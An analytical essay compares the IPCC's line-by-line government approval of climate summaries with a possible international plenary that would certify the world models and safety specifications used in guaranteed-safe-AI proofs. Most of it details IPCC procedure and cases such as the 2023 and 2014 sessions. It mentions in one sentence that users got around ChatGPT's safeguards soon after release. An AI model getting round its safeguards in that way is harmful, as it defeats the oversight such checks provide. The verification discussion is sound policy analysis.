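# IPCC line-by-line government approval as a model for certifying AI world models

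## Background: an approved climate summary and a proof about an AI system

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate change research for governments. Its reports run to thousands of pages, and each opens with a short Summary for Policymakers (SPM). Government delegates go through the summary sentence by sentence, in the presence of scientists who wrote the report, until no government still objects.

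Some AI safety researchers hope that governments will one day rely on another kind of document: a mathematical proof that an AI system stays within set limits. The proof starts from premises about how the world works and which effects are acceptable, and two states that distrust each other could use it only if both accepted those premises. One way to reach that agreement is a plenary (a meeting of all member governments) like the IPCC's. Governments at the IPCC agree to something narrower than people often suppose, and this affects how well the model fits.

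### The IPCC and its layers of material

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Every country that belongs to the WMO or the UN is a member. *UN climate panel head wants swift end to deadlock* (AFP, 2026) counts nearly 200 members. Their representatives meet as the full Panel and in three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation (mainly reducing emissions).

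The IPCC bases its reports on published research and does no modelling of its own. Universities and research centres build climate models, which are computer simulations of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land, and publish the results. The IPCC's working groups pick authors, largely from lists that governments and observer organisations supply, and these authors assess the published work in chapters. The rules for this process are in Appendix A to the Principles Governing IPCC Work, which the IPCC (2013) adopted in 1999 and amended in October 2013. Authors draw mainly on peer-reviewed literature. They must report rival views with significant scientific support, and they express uncertainty in calibrated terms, so that "likely" has a fixed meaning. Outside experts comment on a first draft, then governments and experts both comment on a second.

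The chapters make up the underlying report, and the SPM condenses it. The rules require an SPM to be "policy-relevant but policy-neutral", so authors may describe what a given amount of warming would do to crops or coasts but may not recommend how much warming the world should tolerate.

Governments endorse these layers at three levels. *Approval*, the strongest, means that the text has gone through "detailed, line by line discussion and agreement", and only SPMs receive it. *Adoption* is endorsement section by section. Governments use it for the longer part of a Synthesis Report, which draws the working groups' findings together, and for the overview chapters of Methodology Reports, which are guidelines for counting a country's greenhouse gas emissions. *Acceptance* involves no line-by-line discussion. Governments endorse a set of chapters as a "comprehensive, objective and balanced view"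 of its subject and leave the wording to the authors.

| Material | What governments do with it |
|---|---|
| Summary for Policymakers | Approval, line by line |
| Longer part of a Synthesis Report; overview chapter of a Methodology Report | Adoption, section by section |
| Chapters of a working group's report | Acceptance as a whole |
| Technical Papers, which rework material from existing reports | No endorsement; the IPCC's elected Bureau acts as editorial board |
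| Supporting material: workshop proceedings, guidance notes, software, databases | No endorsement |
| Published studies and climate models | No endorsement; they originate outside the IPCC |

The working group, in which every member government may take part, approves the SPM. The full Panel must then accept it, and can note substantial disagreements but cannot change the text. In a factsheet revised in January 2024, the IPCC describes endorsement as a dialogue between the governments who will use a report and the scientists who write it. The authors are there to make sure that every change to the SPM remains consistent with the chapters.

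Governments at the IPCC approve sentences about results, but never the climate models behind them. In 2021 they approved the sentence that human influence has unequivocally warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land, without approving any model's treatment of clouds. A delegation can press the authors on whether a sentence follows from the chapters, but delegations do not vote on equations or code. Even the software that helps countries apply the IPCC's own emissions guidelines is not endorsed.

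This distance from the models is useful in practice because an important sentence may well still hold if one model later turns out to be faulty. Authors usually base such a sentence on many studies, several models and direct observation, and they attach a level of confidence to it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of research programmes that would give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee before deployment. It argues that the testing now in use can find failures but cannot show that none remain. It cites ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months and whose safeguards users got around within a day of its public release.

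The guarantee needs three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. It has to cover both uncertainty that can be given probabilities and uncertainty that can't. A *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces or checks a proof that the AI system meets the specification in the world model, and the checkable record of that proof is the *proof certificate*. Where a full proof isn't possible, Dalrymple and colleagues would allow weaker guarantees, such as a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation.

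A self-driving car is one of their examples. Its world model would contain the car's machinery, other road users and how they behave, the street layout, the weather and the time of day. Its specification would be a rulebook in which some rules take priority over others, so the car may, for example, cross a lane marking to avoid a cyclist. The verifier would try to show that the driving software obeys the rulebook in every situation the world model allows.

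The proof shows that the car obeys the rulebook if the world behaves as the model describes. It cannot show that the world does behave that way. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them. They raise this as a problem for road tests, but it would equally undermine a proof whose world model held human behaviour fixed.

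They also give a simple formula for how errors in the world model weaken the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and the proof covers *n* steps, the system will meet its specification in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 99 per cent if ε is one in 100,000, but only about 37 per cent if ε is one in 1,000. The same valid proof is used in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how far one trusts the world model.

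The specification can fail just as badly. If the rulebook forbids only collisions, the car could block an ambulance and the certificate would still be valid. Specifications are harder to write for general-purpose systems because "harm" has no sharp boundary. Designers can substitute something easier to measure, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such substitutes tend to stop matching actual harm once a capable system optimises for them.

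Some critics object that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Proponents of world models reply that every method of making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. This is a good reply when the rival method's assumptions stay hidden, but it doesn't establish which value of ε to believe, and people with opposed interests may believe very different ones. Making an assumption explicit also allows a government to object to it.

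### Why rival states would need common premises

Dalrymple and colleagues see a diplomatic use for proof certificates. Parties who hardly trust each other could check that a system conforms to a specification they can all inspect. As a precedent, they cite several nuclear treaties that states ratified in large part because each could verify that the others were not using their nuclear activities for military purposes.

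Another of their examples, managing a data centre, applies well to two rival states. Suppose they have agreed to cap the computing power that any one customer may use, and the first sends the second a certificate containing a proof that its data-centre software enforces the cap. The second state can check the proof without trusting the first. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough to check one. But the world model might leave out a technician who rewires the machines, or the specification might count each job separately, which would let a customer split one enormous job into a hundred permitted ones. In either case, the second state could confirm that the proof is correct and still learn very little about whether the cap is enforced.

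The second state could instead supply its own world model and demand a proof based on that model. The first state would presumably demand the same, and with twenty states, every system might need twenty proofs. A state's private model could also reveal what its intelligence services know about sabotage, or contain assumptions so pessimistic that no foreign system would pass.

The states do not have to settle on a single model. The definition of guaranteed safe AI allows for a set of world models, and a proof that holds in all of them would satisfy a state that believes any one of them. But someone still has to decide which models belong in the set, and each pessimistic model added makes the proof harder to obtain. The parties to the nuclear treaties likewise agreed first on what they would verify.

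Governments are the obvious choice to make such decisions. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to encode society's criteria for risk, ideally through "collective deliberation", and no group of engineers has the standing to decide what risk another country's population should bear. The IPCC has long experience of getting governments with opposed interests to agree on technical sentences, with experts present who can object to false ones. This raises the question of whether a similar plenary could *certify* world models and specifications, meaning decide that states may use them for proofs between one another.

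The fit is worse than it first appears. A world model corresponds to the climate models, which IPCC governments do not endorse. A safety specification is a decision about what is acceptable, and the IPCC keeps such decisions out of its summaries. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI system that designs geoengineering schemes (deliberate interventions in the climate), using a mathematical model of the climate's response as its world model. States that wanted to rely on a proof about that system would have to agree on a climate model and on how much disturbance to the climate they would accept, and the IPCC's procedures have no step for either.

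### The position in December 2026

Diplomacy on AI safety currently concerns tests and oversight, and states do not appear to exchange proof certificates of this kind. On 9 November 2026, nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call, published by the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They committed to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, with shared technical standards, and to sharing information about serious incidents. Neither the United States nor China was among these first signatories. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that 18 heads of state and government had signed, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). At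 the same summit, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, including common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. He wanted it ready within a year, as Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), but he leaves office at the end of December. Neither initiative would require a state to examine or accept a proof certificate. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with standardised tests at Level 2 and the strong guarantees they seek starting at Level 8.

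The UN has a scientific body for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which presented a preliminary report in Geneva in July (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026). Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that this panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from, and he asked for common methods to "evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Common evidence and common methods are close to what an exchange of proofs would require, but requesting them falls far short of agreeing on a world model.

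The IPCC is struggling with decisions much simpler than the content of a model. Its members failed at six meetings in a row to agree when their next assessment reports should appear. In the first week of December they agreed a budget for 2027 but postponed the timetable again, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Dalrymple and colleagues do not mention the IPCC when they discuss coordination between states. Certifying world models through an IPCC-style plenary is therefore a comparison to analyse rather than an existing plan.

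## How a plenary approves a summary sentence by sentence

The IPCC's rules for approving a summary fill about a page. They specify who drafts the SPM and who may comment on it, but leave most of what happens in the plenary to custom. The best evidence of that custom comes from people who attended. In *Governmental Approval*, the political scientist De Pryck draws on first-hand observation of plenaries between 2014 and 2022. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *58th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-58)* (2023) covers the March 2023 meeting in Interlaken, Switzerland, almost paragraph by paragraph. Governments at that meeting approved the SPM of the Synthesis Report that closed the IPCC's sixth assessment.

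### Before the session

Governments influence a report long before they approve its summary. They first agree on its outline, and De Pryck found that delegates contested wording at that stage. Some oil-producing countries, for example, have opposed the words "fossil fuel" in chapter outlines.

The two co-chairs of a working group are responsible for drafting the SPM, which they do while the authors are still writing the chapters. Experts and governments review it alongside the second draft of the full report. Each government normally has at least eight weeks to send one integrated set of comments. The revised final draft then goes back to governments for another round of written comments shortly before the approval session. This last round was already usual practice when the IPCC (2011) wrote it into the rules.

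According to De Pryck, authors and members of the Bureau (the elected scientists who lead the IPCC) use the written comments to prepare for the plenary. They check whether each statement is "defendable", meaning that they can trace the reasoning behind it, and whether it crosses a government's "red line". They drop or soften some statements in advance and prepare to defend others. In *Inside the IPCC*, which draws on twelve author meetings and more than 200 interviews, O'Reilly, Vardy and colleagues similarly report that authors pick up the habits of diplomats, including a preference for wording that is politically acceptable because it looks neutral.

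Some of the governments' influence is therefore invisible by the time the session opens. Readers can reconstruct part of it from the review drafts, comments and authors' replies, which the IPCC publishes once a report is final, but they can't recover sentences that authors decided not to write.

### In the room

An approval session usually takes a week, or two weeks when held online. Delegates sit in alphabetical order by country, facing a podium with the authors and Bureau members. A screen shows the draft with tracked changes, and the chair opens one sentence at a time for discussion. If nobody wants to speak, the chair records the sentence as agreed. Delegates at IPCC-58 agreed to several paragraphs this way, including one on progress in adaptation planning.

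A delegate who objects takes the floor to ask a question, propose new wording or call for a deletion. Other delegations then support or oppose the proposal, while the authors confer and accept it, refuse it or offer their own wording. The accepted grounds for an objection are that a sentence is unclear, inaccurate, unbalanced, irrelevant to policy, or too close to telling governments what to do. A delegate with a political motive will normally use one of these grounds too. De Pryck nevertheless judges that most comments make the summary clearer, and that some make the authors' more abstract statements concrete.

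If this doesn't settle the matter, the chair can "park" the sentence and return to it later. If only a few delegations disagree, the chair may call a *huddle*, an informal conversation at the back of the hall or in the corridor. If the disagreement is wider, the chair can use a *contact group*, a formal parallel meeting with its own room. Two government delegates chair it, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. A contact group can run for days, and any text it agrees on goes back to the plenary, where any delegation can still object. In 2011 one member of an IPCC task group wanted contact groups to start sooner. The other members saw the point but concluded that this required efficient chairing rather than new rules.

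One sentence from IPCC-58 went through most of these stages. The draft named Africa, the least developed countries and small island states as the places that would suffer most if governments delayed cutting emissions. Mexico asked for Latin America as well. The authors offered to replace the list with a general phrase about developing countries, but Norway and others refused to drop the island states when many of those states' delegates had already gone home. The chair set the sentence aside. The authors came back with a longer list that included "Central and South America". Mexico, which this phrase seemed to leave out, insisted on "Latin America". The authors declined because the literature did not support it, and the chair set the sentence aside again. A huddle then produced a footnote explaining that southern Mexico belongs to one of the climate subregions in question, and the plenary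 approved the text.

The chair takes a sentence as agreed when no delegate asks for the floor, and then moves on to the next. Delegations only have to stop objecting to a sentence, not declare that they believe it.

### What the authors can and cannot stop

The main safeguard for the science is the requirement that the SPM stay consistent with the full report. To ensure this, section 4.4 of Appendix A provides that the coordinating lead authors, who head the chapter teams, "should be consulted", but it gives them no right to refuse a change. A plenary that approved a sentence after these authors told it the sentence was wrong would violate the consistency requirement but still comply with the consultation clause.

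In practice the authors have much more power than this. De Pryck writes that the IPCC generally cannot accept a change without their consent, because doing so would expose it to severe criticism. Participants often say that the authors "hold the pen", a phrase the Earth Negotiations Bulletin also uses. At IPCC-58 the authors turned down Iran's request to mention natural causes of warming, saying that these contributed very little. They also refused India's request to list the lifetime of each greenhouse gas, because scientists have no agreed figure for carbon dioxide. The Bulletin reports no case at that plenary of governments pushing a sentence through over the authors' stated scientific objection. But it doesn't cover what was said in the huddles and contact groups, where authors probably face much of the pressure.

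A change needs the authors' consent, but that isn't enough to get it approved. New Zealand proposed saying that carbon dioxide, "followed by" methane, had driven warming. The authors accepted this, but Saudi Arabia and China did not, and the wording was dropped. A bigger loss was a figure showing the chain of causes from emissions to warming, which France wanted to move from the longer report into the SPM. Fifteen countries spoke in support, but Saudi Arabia, India and China opposed it. A huddle failed to agree, and the figure stayed out. Jim Skea, then a working group co-chair and now chair of the IPCC, told the plenary that many authors shared the disappointment but respected the outcome.

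Governments can also delete a passage that the authors want to keep, provided that no government insists on keeping it. De Pryck recounts a case from the fifth assessment, first-hand details of which come from the philosopher John Broome, one of the assessment's authors. Delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, the delegates became more cooperative, and the two sides reached agreement the next day. The threat worked because governments want the scientists' names on the summary. But authors can hardly threaten to resign over every paragraph, and most deletions don't warrant it.

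Authors have something close to a veto over false or unsupported wording, but almost no power to prevent omissions. The veto works because a public quarrel would damage the IPCC, but it depends on people who are under strong pressure to compromise and very tired by the end of a session. On the last morning of IPCC-58, China asked why the word "countries" had become "regions" in a paragraph on finance. An author replied that the authors were "as depleted as delegates" and could not remember, and they changed it back.

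### Calibrated language and the line of sight

Two drafting conventions make the authors' position easier to defend. One is calibrated uncertainty language, which uses two scales. For *confidence* there are five levels, from very low to very high, and authors choose one by judging how strong the evidence is and how far the studies agree. For *likelihood* the words stand for probabilities:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
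|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

In ordinary diplomatic drafting, a delegation can propose "likely" instead of "very likely" as a small concession. In an SPM, that change would lower the stated probability from at least 90 per cent to at least 66 per cent, and the authors can ask which study justifies it. The authors also choose the qualifiers. At IPCC-58, Ecuador questioned the "high confidence" attached to a sentence on how fast the planet had warmed over the past 50 years, and India wanted the sentence deleted. Hoesung Lee, the IPCC's chair at the time, reminded the delegates that qualifiers were the authors' responsibility. The sentence stayed in, with one technical term changed.

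The scales set how strongly the authors state a finding, but they don't keep it from being left out or surrounded by other properly qualified findings that lead readers away from it.

The other convention is that statements in an SPM carry references, in curly brackets, to the sections of the underlying report that support them. Participants call this the "line of sight", and anyone in the room can appeal to it. The United States used it at IPCC-58 to oppose a sentence from China about political and legal barriers to technology transfer. Saudi Arabia used it to object to the authors' proposed wording on climate finance, which its delegation said it could not find anywhere in the reports. Delegates who asked for a mention of military emissions were told that the working group reports had not covered them, so the Synthesis Report could not either.

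As this last case shows, the convention excludes a true and relevant statement if no chapter contains it, and some chapters are years old by the time of a Synthesis Report. But it also means that delegates argue about whether a statement is in the report rather than whether it is true, and diplomats are much more likely to settle that question.

### Changing the chapters to match the summary

Changes to the summary can require changes to the chapters it cites, which participants describe as changes "trickling back". Section 4.5 of Appendix A allows authors to alter chapters after governments have accepted them. Apart from grammar and minor editing, the only permitted changes are those "necessary to ensure consistency with the Summary for Policymakers". The lead authors must list the consistency changes in writing, and the Panel must have the list when it is asked to accept the summary.

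Section 4.6 sets the order of approval for a Synthesis Report. The Panel first provisionally approves the Summary for Policymakers (SPM) line by line. It then goes through the longer report section by section, noting where the text has to change to conform to the SPM or to the earlier reports. The authors make the changes, and Bureau members who are not authors check them. The Panel adopts the longer report and gives the SPM final approval only after these checks.

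The requests at IPCC-58 illustrate the kinds of changes carried back from the SPM to the longer report. Germany pointed out that the SPM now called for "deep, rapid and sustained" cuts in emissions, but the longer report did not yet use the phrase. The United States noted that a sentence on heavy-duty trucks was missing. Saudi Arabia wanted the longer report to add that certain measures depend on national circumstances. These requests mostly concern emphasis and consistent wording, although a phrase about national circumstances is not neutral in climate diplomacy.

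Saudi Arabia also asked for the removal of a sentence from the longer report because the plenary had cut it from the SPM. Delegates then argued about what consistency between the two texts means. France thought the answer depended on whether delegates had failed to agree on the sentence or had simply thought it unsuitable for a summary. Switzerland argued that the SPM has to be grounded in the longer report, but the report may contain more. An author explained that the sentence had been cut for brevity and still belonged in the longer text. The Swiss reading of the consistency rule seems better. On that reading, cutting a sentence from the summary never requires cutting it from the report, because the report can say more than its summary without contradicting it.

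The dispute over such changes that is best known outside the IPCC predates the present rules. Governments approved the physical science summary of the second assessment in Madrid in November 1995. Benjamin Santer, lead author of the chapter on detecting human influence on the climate, then revised that chapter. In June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz accused the IPCC in the *Wall Street Journal* of removing expressions of doubt from a text that scientists had already accepted. Santer and his colleagues replied that they had made the changes in response to comments from reviewers and governments, as the procedures required, and that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length.

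When chapters are edited to match the approved Summary for Policymakers, critics see political interference in reviewed science, while defenders see authors finishing their own text in the open. The critics are partly right, because consistency between the two documents doesn't show which one was changed to fit the other. If governments weakened a sentence in the summary and the authors then weakened the chapter to match, the two would still agree. The safeguards against this are the authors' control of both texts and the written list of changes. Editing the chapters to match the summary is therefore harmless only as long as the authors can refuse unsound changes to the summary.

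### Putting dissent on the record

Principle 10 of the IPCC's governing principles requires delegates to use their "best endeavours" to reach consensus. If they cannot agree on a procedural question, the general regulations of the World Meteorological Organization apply, which provide for voting. Governments do not vote on whether to approve, adopt or accept a report. If they disagree, they explain their views and can have them recorded, either in the scientific document itself (for example in a footnote) if the disagreement is about science, or in the report of the session if it is about policy or procedure.

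Dissenting scientists can have their views reported earlier, in the chapters. Skea (2025) points out in slides that they must report rival views, including valid ones that the lead authors cannot reconcile with the consensus.

According to De Pryck, governments rarely want their names in the SPM and usually ask for a note in the minutes instead. The United States did so at IPCC-58 in a dispute over Figure 4.6 of the longer report, which showed that investment in cutting emissions would have to rise in every sector and region. China and Mexico stressed that many developing countries wanted to keep the figure. The Netherlands, Switzerland, Canada and the United States wanted it removed because governments had not approved it in the earlier working group report. Lee asked delegates to stop debating the figure's merits, the plenary approved the page with the figure on it, and the United States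 stated its opposition for the record. The plenary was adopting the longer report here, not approving the SPM line by line, but Principle 10 covers both.

The same session also showed that a government that can still block text may see little value in a recorded objection. Brazil objected to a paragraph on electric vehicles that did not mention biofuels. Lee pleaded for the text to stand and offered to record Brazil's comment in the minutes under Principle 10. Brazil replied that this was not enough. The authors then added a sentence on sustainable biofuels from an earlier SPM, and the plenary approved the paragraph.

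A government can also let every sentence pass and then distance itself from the text as a whole. After the plenary approved the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States had a statement included in the meeting report that approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement of all of the findings". This fits the practice of approval by silence, in which a government that stops objecting does not commit itself to believing the text or acting on it.

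### The rules since 2013

The procedures for reports appear not to have changed since October 2013. The IPCC's (2026) chronology of amendments lists a 2013 adjustment to the deadlines for correcting errors. Later entries concern the size and election of the Bureau, conflicts of interest, gender policy and researchers' access to meetings. The Panel is supposed to review its principles at least every five years, but the pandemic disrupted the review due in 2020.

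The IPCC returned to the subject in Bangkok in March 2026. One Bureau member, Şiir Kılkış, had pointed to a "void" in the procedures because they contain no plan for an approval session that ends without consensus. Nineteen delegations submitted proposals, which the IPCC (2026) collated. Saudi Arabia denied that there was any gap, and India held that without consensus there can be no approval and no report. Principle 10 can be read less strictly, since it provides for recording differing views. The United Kingdom wanted to formalise voting, but only on procedural questions. Switzerland and Sweden opposed any change to the principles and would consider only minor changes to the appendices, which contain the approval rules.

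The IPCC announced at the close of the meeting that it would return to the review at future sessions. The December meeting, which postponed the report timetable again, did not take up the review. Its agenda covered only the timetable and the budget, as Bomzan (2026) reported in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*. Governments will probably approve the next summaries under the 2013 rules.

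### IPCC-58 by the clock

Under section 4.6, approving and adopting a Synthesis Report should take five to seven working days. The organisers of IPCC-58 planned for five.

| March 2023 | Progress |
|---|---|
| Monday 13 | The session opens and delegates start on the SPM |
| Tuesday 14 | Evening sittings begin |
| Thursday 16, 2:00 am | A night sitting ends |
| Friday 17, about 6:35 pm | Scheduled end of the meeting; delegates work on through the night |
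| Saturday 18, night | Many delegates, especially from developing countries, have left |
| Sunday 19, 9:30 am | The plenary provisionally approves the SPM |
| Sunday 19, 4:20 pm | The plenary resumes, to adopt the longer report |
| Sunday 19, 7:35 pm | Lee closes the meeting, 49 hours late |

Overruns are normal. Lee told delegates that the Panel had "never finished an approval" on schedule.

The pace can be worked out roughly. The SPM had 18 headline statements and 83 numbered sub-paragraphs, or 101 passages in all. At about 100 words each, this makes a text of some 10,000 words, not counting seven figures, a box and the footnotes, which took up a good deal of time as well. For the hours, suppose that delegates worked on the SPM for seven hours on Monday, eleven on Tuesday, fifteen on Wednesday and eleven on Thursday, and then from nine on Friday morning until half past nine on Sunday with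 no real break. That comes to about 92 hours:

10,000 words ÷ 92 hours ≈ 110 words per hour

The plenary approved about one short paragraph an hour. If every hour from Monday at ten to Sunday morning is counted, including sleep, the rate falls to about 70 words an hour. Both inputs are estimates, so the true working rate might be 90 or 140 words an hour, but it was certainly not 500. A person could read the whole text aloud in a little over an hour. The rate understates the labour because contact groups and huddles were working on other passages at the same time.

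Adoption was far quicker. The plenary dealt with the longer report on Sunday afternoon in at most three and a quarter hours, including closing statements. Section 4.6 provides for a text of 30 to 50 pages, so even at 30 pages the delegates covered about nine pages an hour. They were exhausted by then, but adoption also involves much less work for them, since they consider up to a page at a time and leave the redrafting to the authors.

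The plenary also approved the SPM itself at an uneven pace. It approved at least 20 of the 101 passages between midnight and 9:30 on the final morning, about twice the average speed. Contact groups had already settled some of these. For the rest, delegates had informally agreed to leave the text alone unless a change was absolutely necessary, because so many countries were no longer there to defend their interests. The United States and Saudi Arabia, which seldom agreed that week, both asked the plenary to accept the authors' version of the headline statement about paths to lower emissions unchanged. By contrast, well over a dozen countries had commented on the opening paragraph about how much the planet has warmed. How closely governments examined a sentence thus depended partly on its importance and partly on how late in the session they reached it.

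## What approval changes in the text

Approval usually makes a summary longer, but length is a poor measure of what governments changed, because a summary can gain two thousand words and still lose its most contested findings.

### Eight summaries, before and after

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared drafts with approved texts for eight summaries for policymakers, covering the three working group reports and the Synthesis Report in the fourth (2007) and fifth (2013–14) assessments. All eight grew by 17 to 53 per cent between the draft that governments received for comment and the final version. Excluding figures and tables, the average length rose from 5,572 to 7,270 words in the fourth assessment and from 8,309 to 10,518 in the fifth.

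Mach and colleagues also calculated the ratio of words deleted to words added in each summary. For six of the eight it was between 0.07 and 0.17, or at least about six words added for every one deleted. The ratio was much higher for the 2007 summary on impacts (0.47) and the 2014 summary on mitigation (0.33), both of which were approved in unusually tense sessions. The tension may have caused the cuts, or IPCC authors may have rewritten so much beforehand that delegates struggled to keep up, which created the tension.

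Passages on politically sensitive subjects mostly grew as well, often by more than the summaries around them:

| Passage in the fifth assessment | Words in draft | Words approved | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed temperature rise | 132 | 217 | +64% |
| Decadal variability and the warming "hiatus" | 54 | 128 | +137% |
| Cumulative emissions | 145 | 275 | +90% |
| Global economic impacts | 113 | 259 | +129% |
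| Transformation (fundamental change in response to warming) | 163 | 153 | −6% |
| Box on dangerous climate change, impacts summary | 445 | 593 | +33% |
| Approaches to mitigation, including ethics | 911 | 1,027 | +13% |
| International cooperation | 677 | 233 | −66% |
| Box on dangerous climate change, Synthesis Report | 156 | 0 | −100% |

The finding on cumulative emissions survived approval despite strong opposition, and the passage on it almost doubled in length. It introduced the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that the world can emit before warming passes a given level. According to *Changing climate change*, this was among the most controversial topics at the September 2013 session and reportedly the last part of the summary to gain approval. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions, and critics of one figure complained that it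 focused only on carbon dioxide and ignored other gases. The authors had expected such resistance because of review comments and rumours, and had prepared the chapter with it in mind.

### One summary, edit by edit

Mach and colleagues catalogued all 886 changes between the draft and the approved text of the 2014 summary on impacts and adaptation. The summary's writers made 598 of them before the plenary session, while working through governments' written comments. The other 288 came during the session and made up a third of the changes but 46 per cent of the added length.

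The researchers then assigned each change two purposes from a list of eleven, or a single purpose where one was enough to describe it:

| Purpose | Share before the session | Share in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| Explanation | 12% | 14% |
| Emphasis | 9% | 12% |
| Comprehensiveness (more examples or concepts) | 8% | 15% |
| Typographical adjustment | 8% | 4% |
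| Policy relevance | 6% | 15% |
| Degree of qualification | 5% | 6% |
| Balance | 3% | 5% |
| Background context | 1% | 0% |
| Rules and conventions of approval | 0% | 1% |

Before the plenary, authors mostly made the text clearer and more rigorous. In the plenary, delegates asked for examples and for points that mattered to their own policies. They approved three long tables of examples fairly quickly, probably because authors could easily add another entry to a table. Only 6 per cent of the purposes behind plenary changes were to adjust how qualified a statement was, so hedging explains little of what governments changed in this summary.

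During approval, four of the eight summaries became easier to read on the Flesch scale, which scores a text by the length of its words and sentences, and four did not. Most of the eight also became more cohesive, linking their ideas more explicitly.

Three of the study's four authors had edited the summary whose changes they classified. One of them, Chris Field, had co-chaired the working group that produced it and praised the approval process as "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*. Katharine Mach, another editor, classified the changes, and Patrick Freeman, who was not an editor, checked the classifications. The editors' familiarity with the text helped them identify reasons for changes that an outsider would have missed, but they were also assessing their own work.

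The categories are a bigger problem, because none of the eleven covers a change made to protect a country's interests. If a delegation had a phrase removed because the wording weakened its position in treaty talks, the researchers would have had to file the change under emphasis, balance or policy relevance. They also counted a corrected preposition the same as a deleted finding. The 886 changes are good evidence that most editing during approval is ordinary, but they can't show how much of the rest is political. This summary also came from one of the calmer sessions.

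The 598 earlier changes could also be political, even though scientists made them. *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) argues that shared nationality between authors and governments can bias such reports, and applies the argument to government comments on the most recent mitigation summary.

### The deletions of 2014

The largest cuts in the fifth assessment came in Berlin in April 2014, when governments met to approve the mitigation summary. At the time, they were also negotiating the treaty that became the Paris Agreement. The draft showed how emissions had changed in each of the World Bank's four country income groups. Emissions from industrialised countries had started to level off, while those from upper-middle-income countries were growing rapidly, as Pidcock (2014) explains in *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics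 in the latest summary*.

A contact group argued about the income groups for three days. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), the IPCC authors defended them on statistical grounds, saying that income was the most important determinant of emissions among the indicators they had assessed, and that using four groups kept differences small within groups and large between them. Opponents replied that many other variables mattered, that sorting countries by their income at a single date biased the results, and that income did not "capture history", meaning the emissions by which rich countries had grown rich. Some proposed dividing the world into developed and developing countries, or into five regions. The authors answered that this would hide the poorest countries, whose emissions remained low.

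The point about a single date is fair, and a footnote could have dealt with it. But opponents also said openly that negotiators would use the summary in the treaty talks. On the last day, the authors offered four slightly different groups and removed the word "income" except in a footnote on methods. Several countries still refused, so their real objection was probably to the grouping itself. The countries that defended the income groups had interests too, since the figures drew attention to recent growth in emissions outside the industrialised world.

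The plenary then agreed to delete the figures. Mach and colleagues counted three whole figures and ten panels removed from the summary that had grouped countries by region or income. Delegates tried to agree on words to replace them, but many rejected "developed countries" and "developing countries" as well. The authors thought that phrases such as "some other countries" would add nothing, and proposed deleting the related text, including two whole paragraphs. Finally, China, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Egypt opposed keeping any reference to the chapters where readers could find the deleted material, and the plenary removed two of these references.

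These cuts did not all favour the same side. One deleted figure compared the emissions produced inside a country with those caused by what its people consume, a comparison that can make an exporting country look better. Many delegates regretted losing it.

#### International cooperation

The section on international cooperation reached the plenary at about ten o'clock on the last Friday night. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, shared the main responsibility for drafting it. Delegates would not discuss it in plenary, so the co-chairs gave a contact group two hours to produce an acceptable text. The plenary approved the result at about three in the morning.

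*Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins, 2014) includes a letter of protest Stavins sent to the three co-chairs. He estimated that the group had cut almost 75 per cent of the section, including nearly all the explanations and examples under its bold headings. Mach and colleagues' lower figure of 66 per cent comes from an earlier draft. More than once, one or two countries were enough to remove an example or a sentence. Several delegates, perhaps most, were also negotiators in the UN climate talks, and Stavins saw an "irreconcilable conflict of interest" in asking them to approve an assessment of their own work. He didn't blame individual countries, since almost all of them behaved the same way. He added in Resources' *Understanding the IPCC* that the delegates had not questioned whether the deleted passages were scientifically valid.

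The co-chairs conceded most of the facts in their reply, the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014). They wrote that the deletions happened because governments were unlikely to approve all of the findings. They maintained that the summary was still scientifically credible because the authors had agreed to the final text. They also pointed out, as Stavins had, that the chapters and the Technical Summary (a longer summary that governments do not approve line by line) were unaffected.

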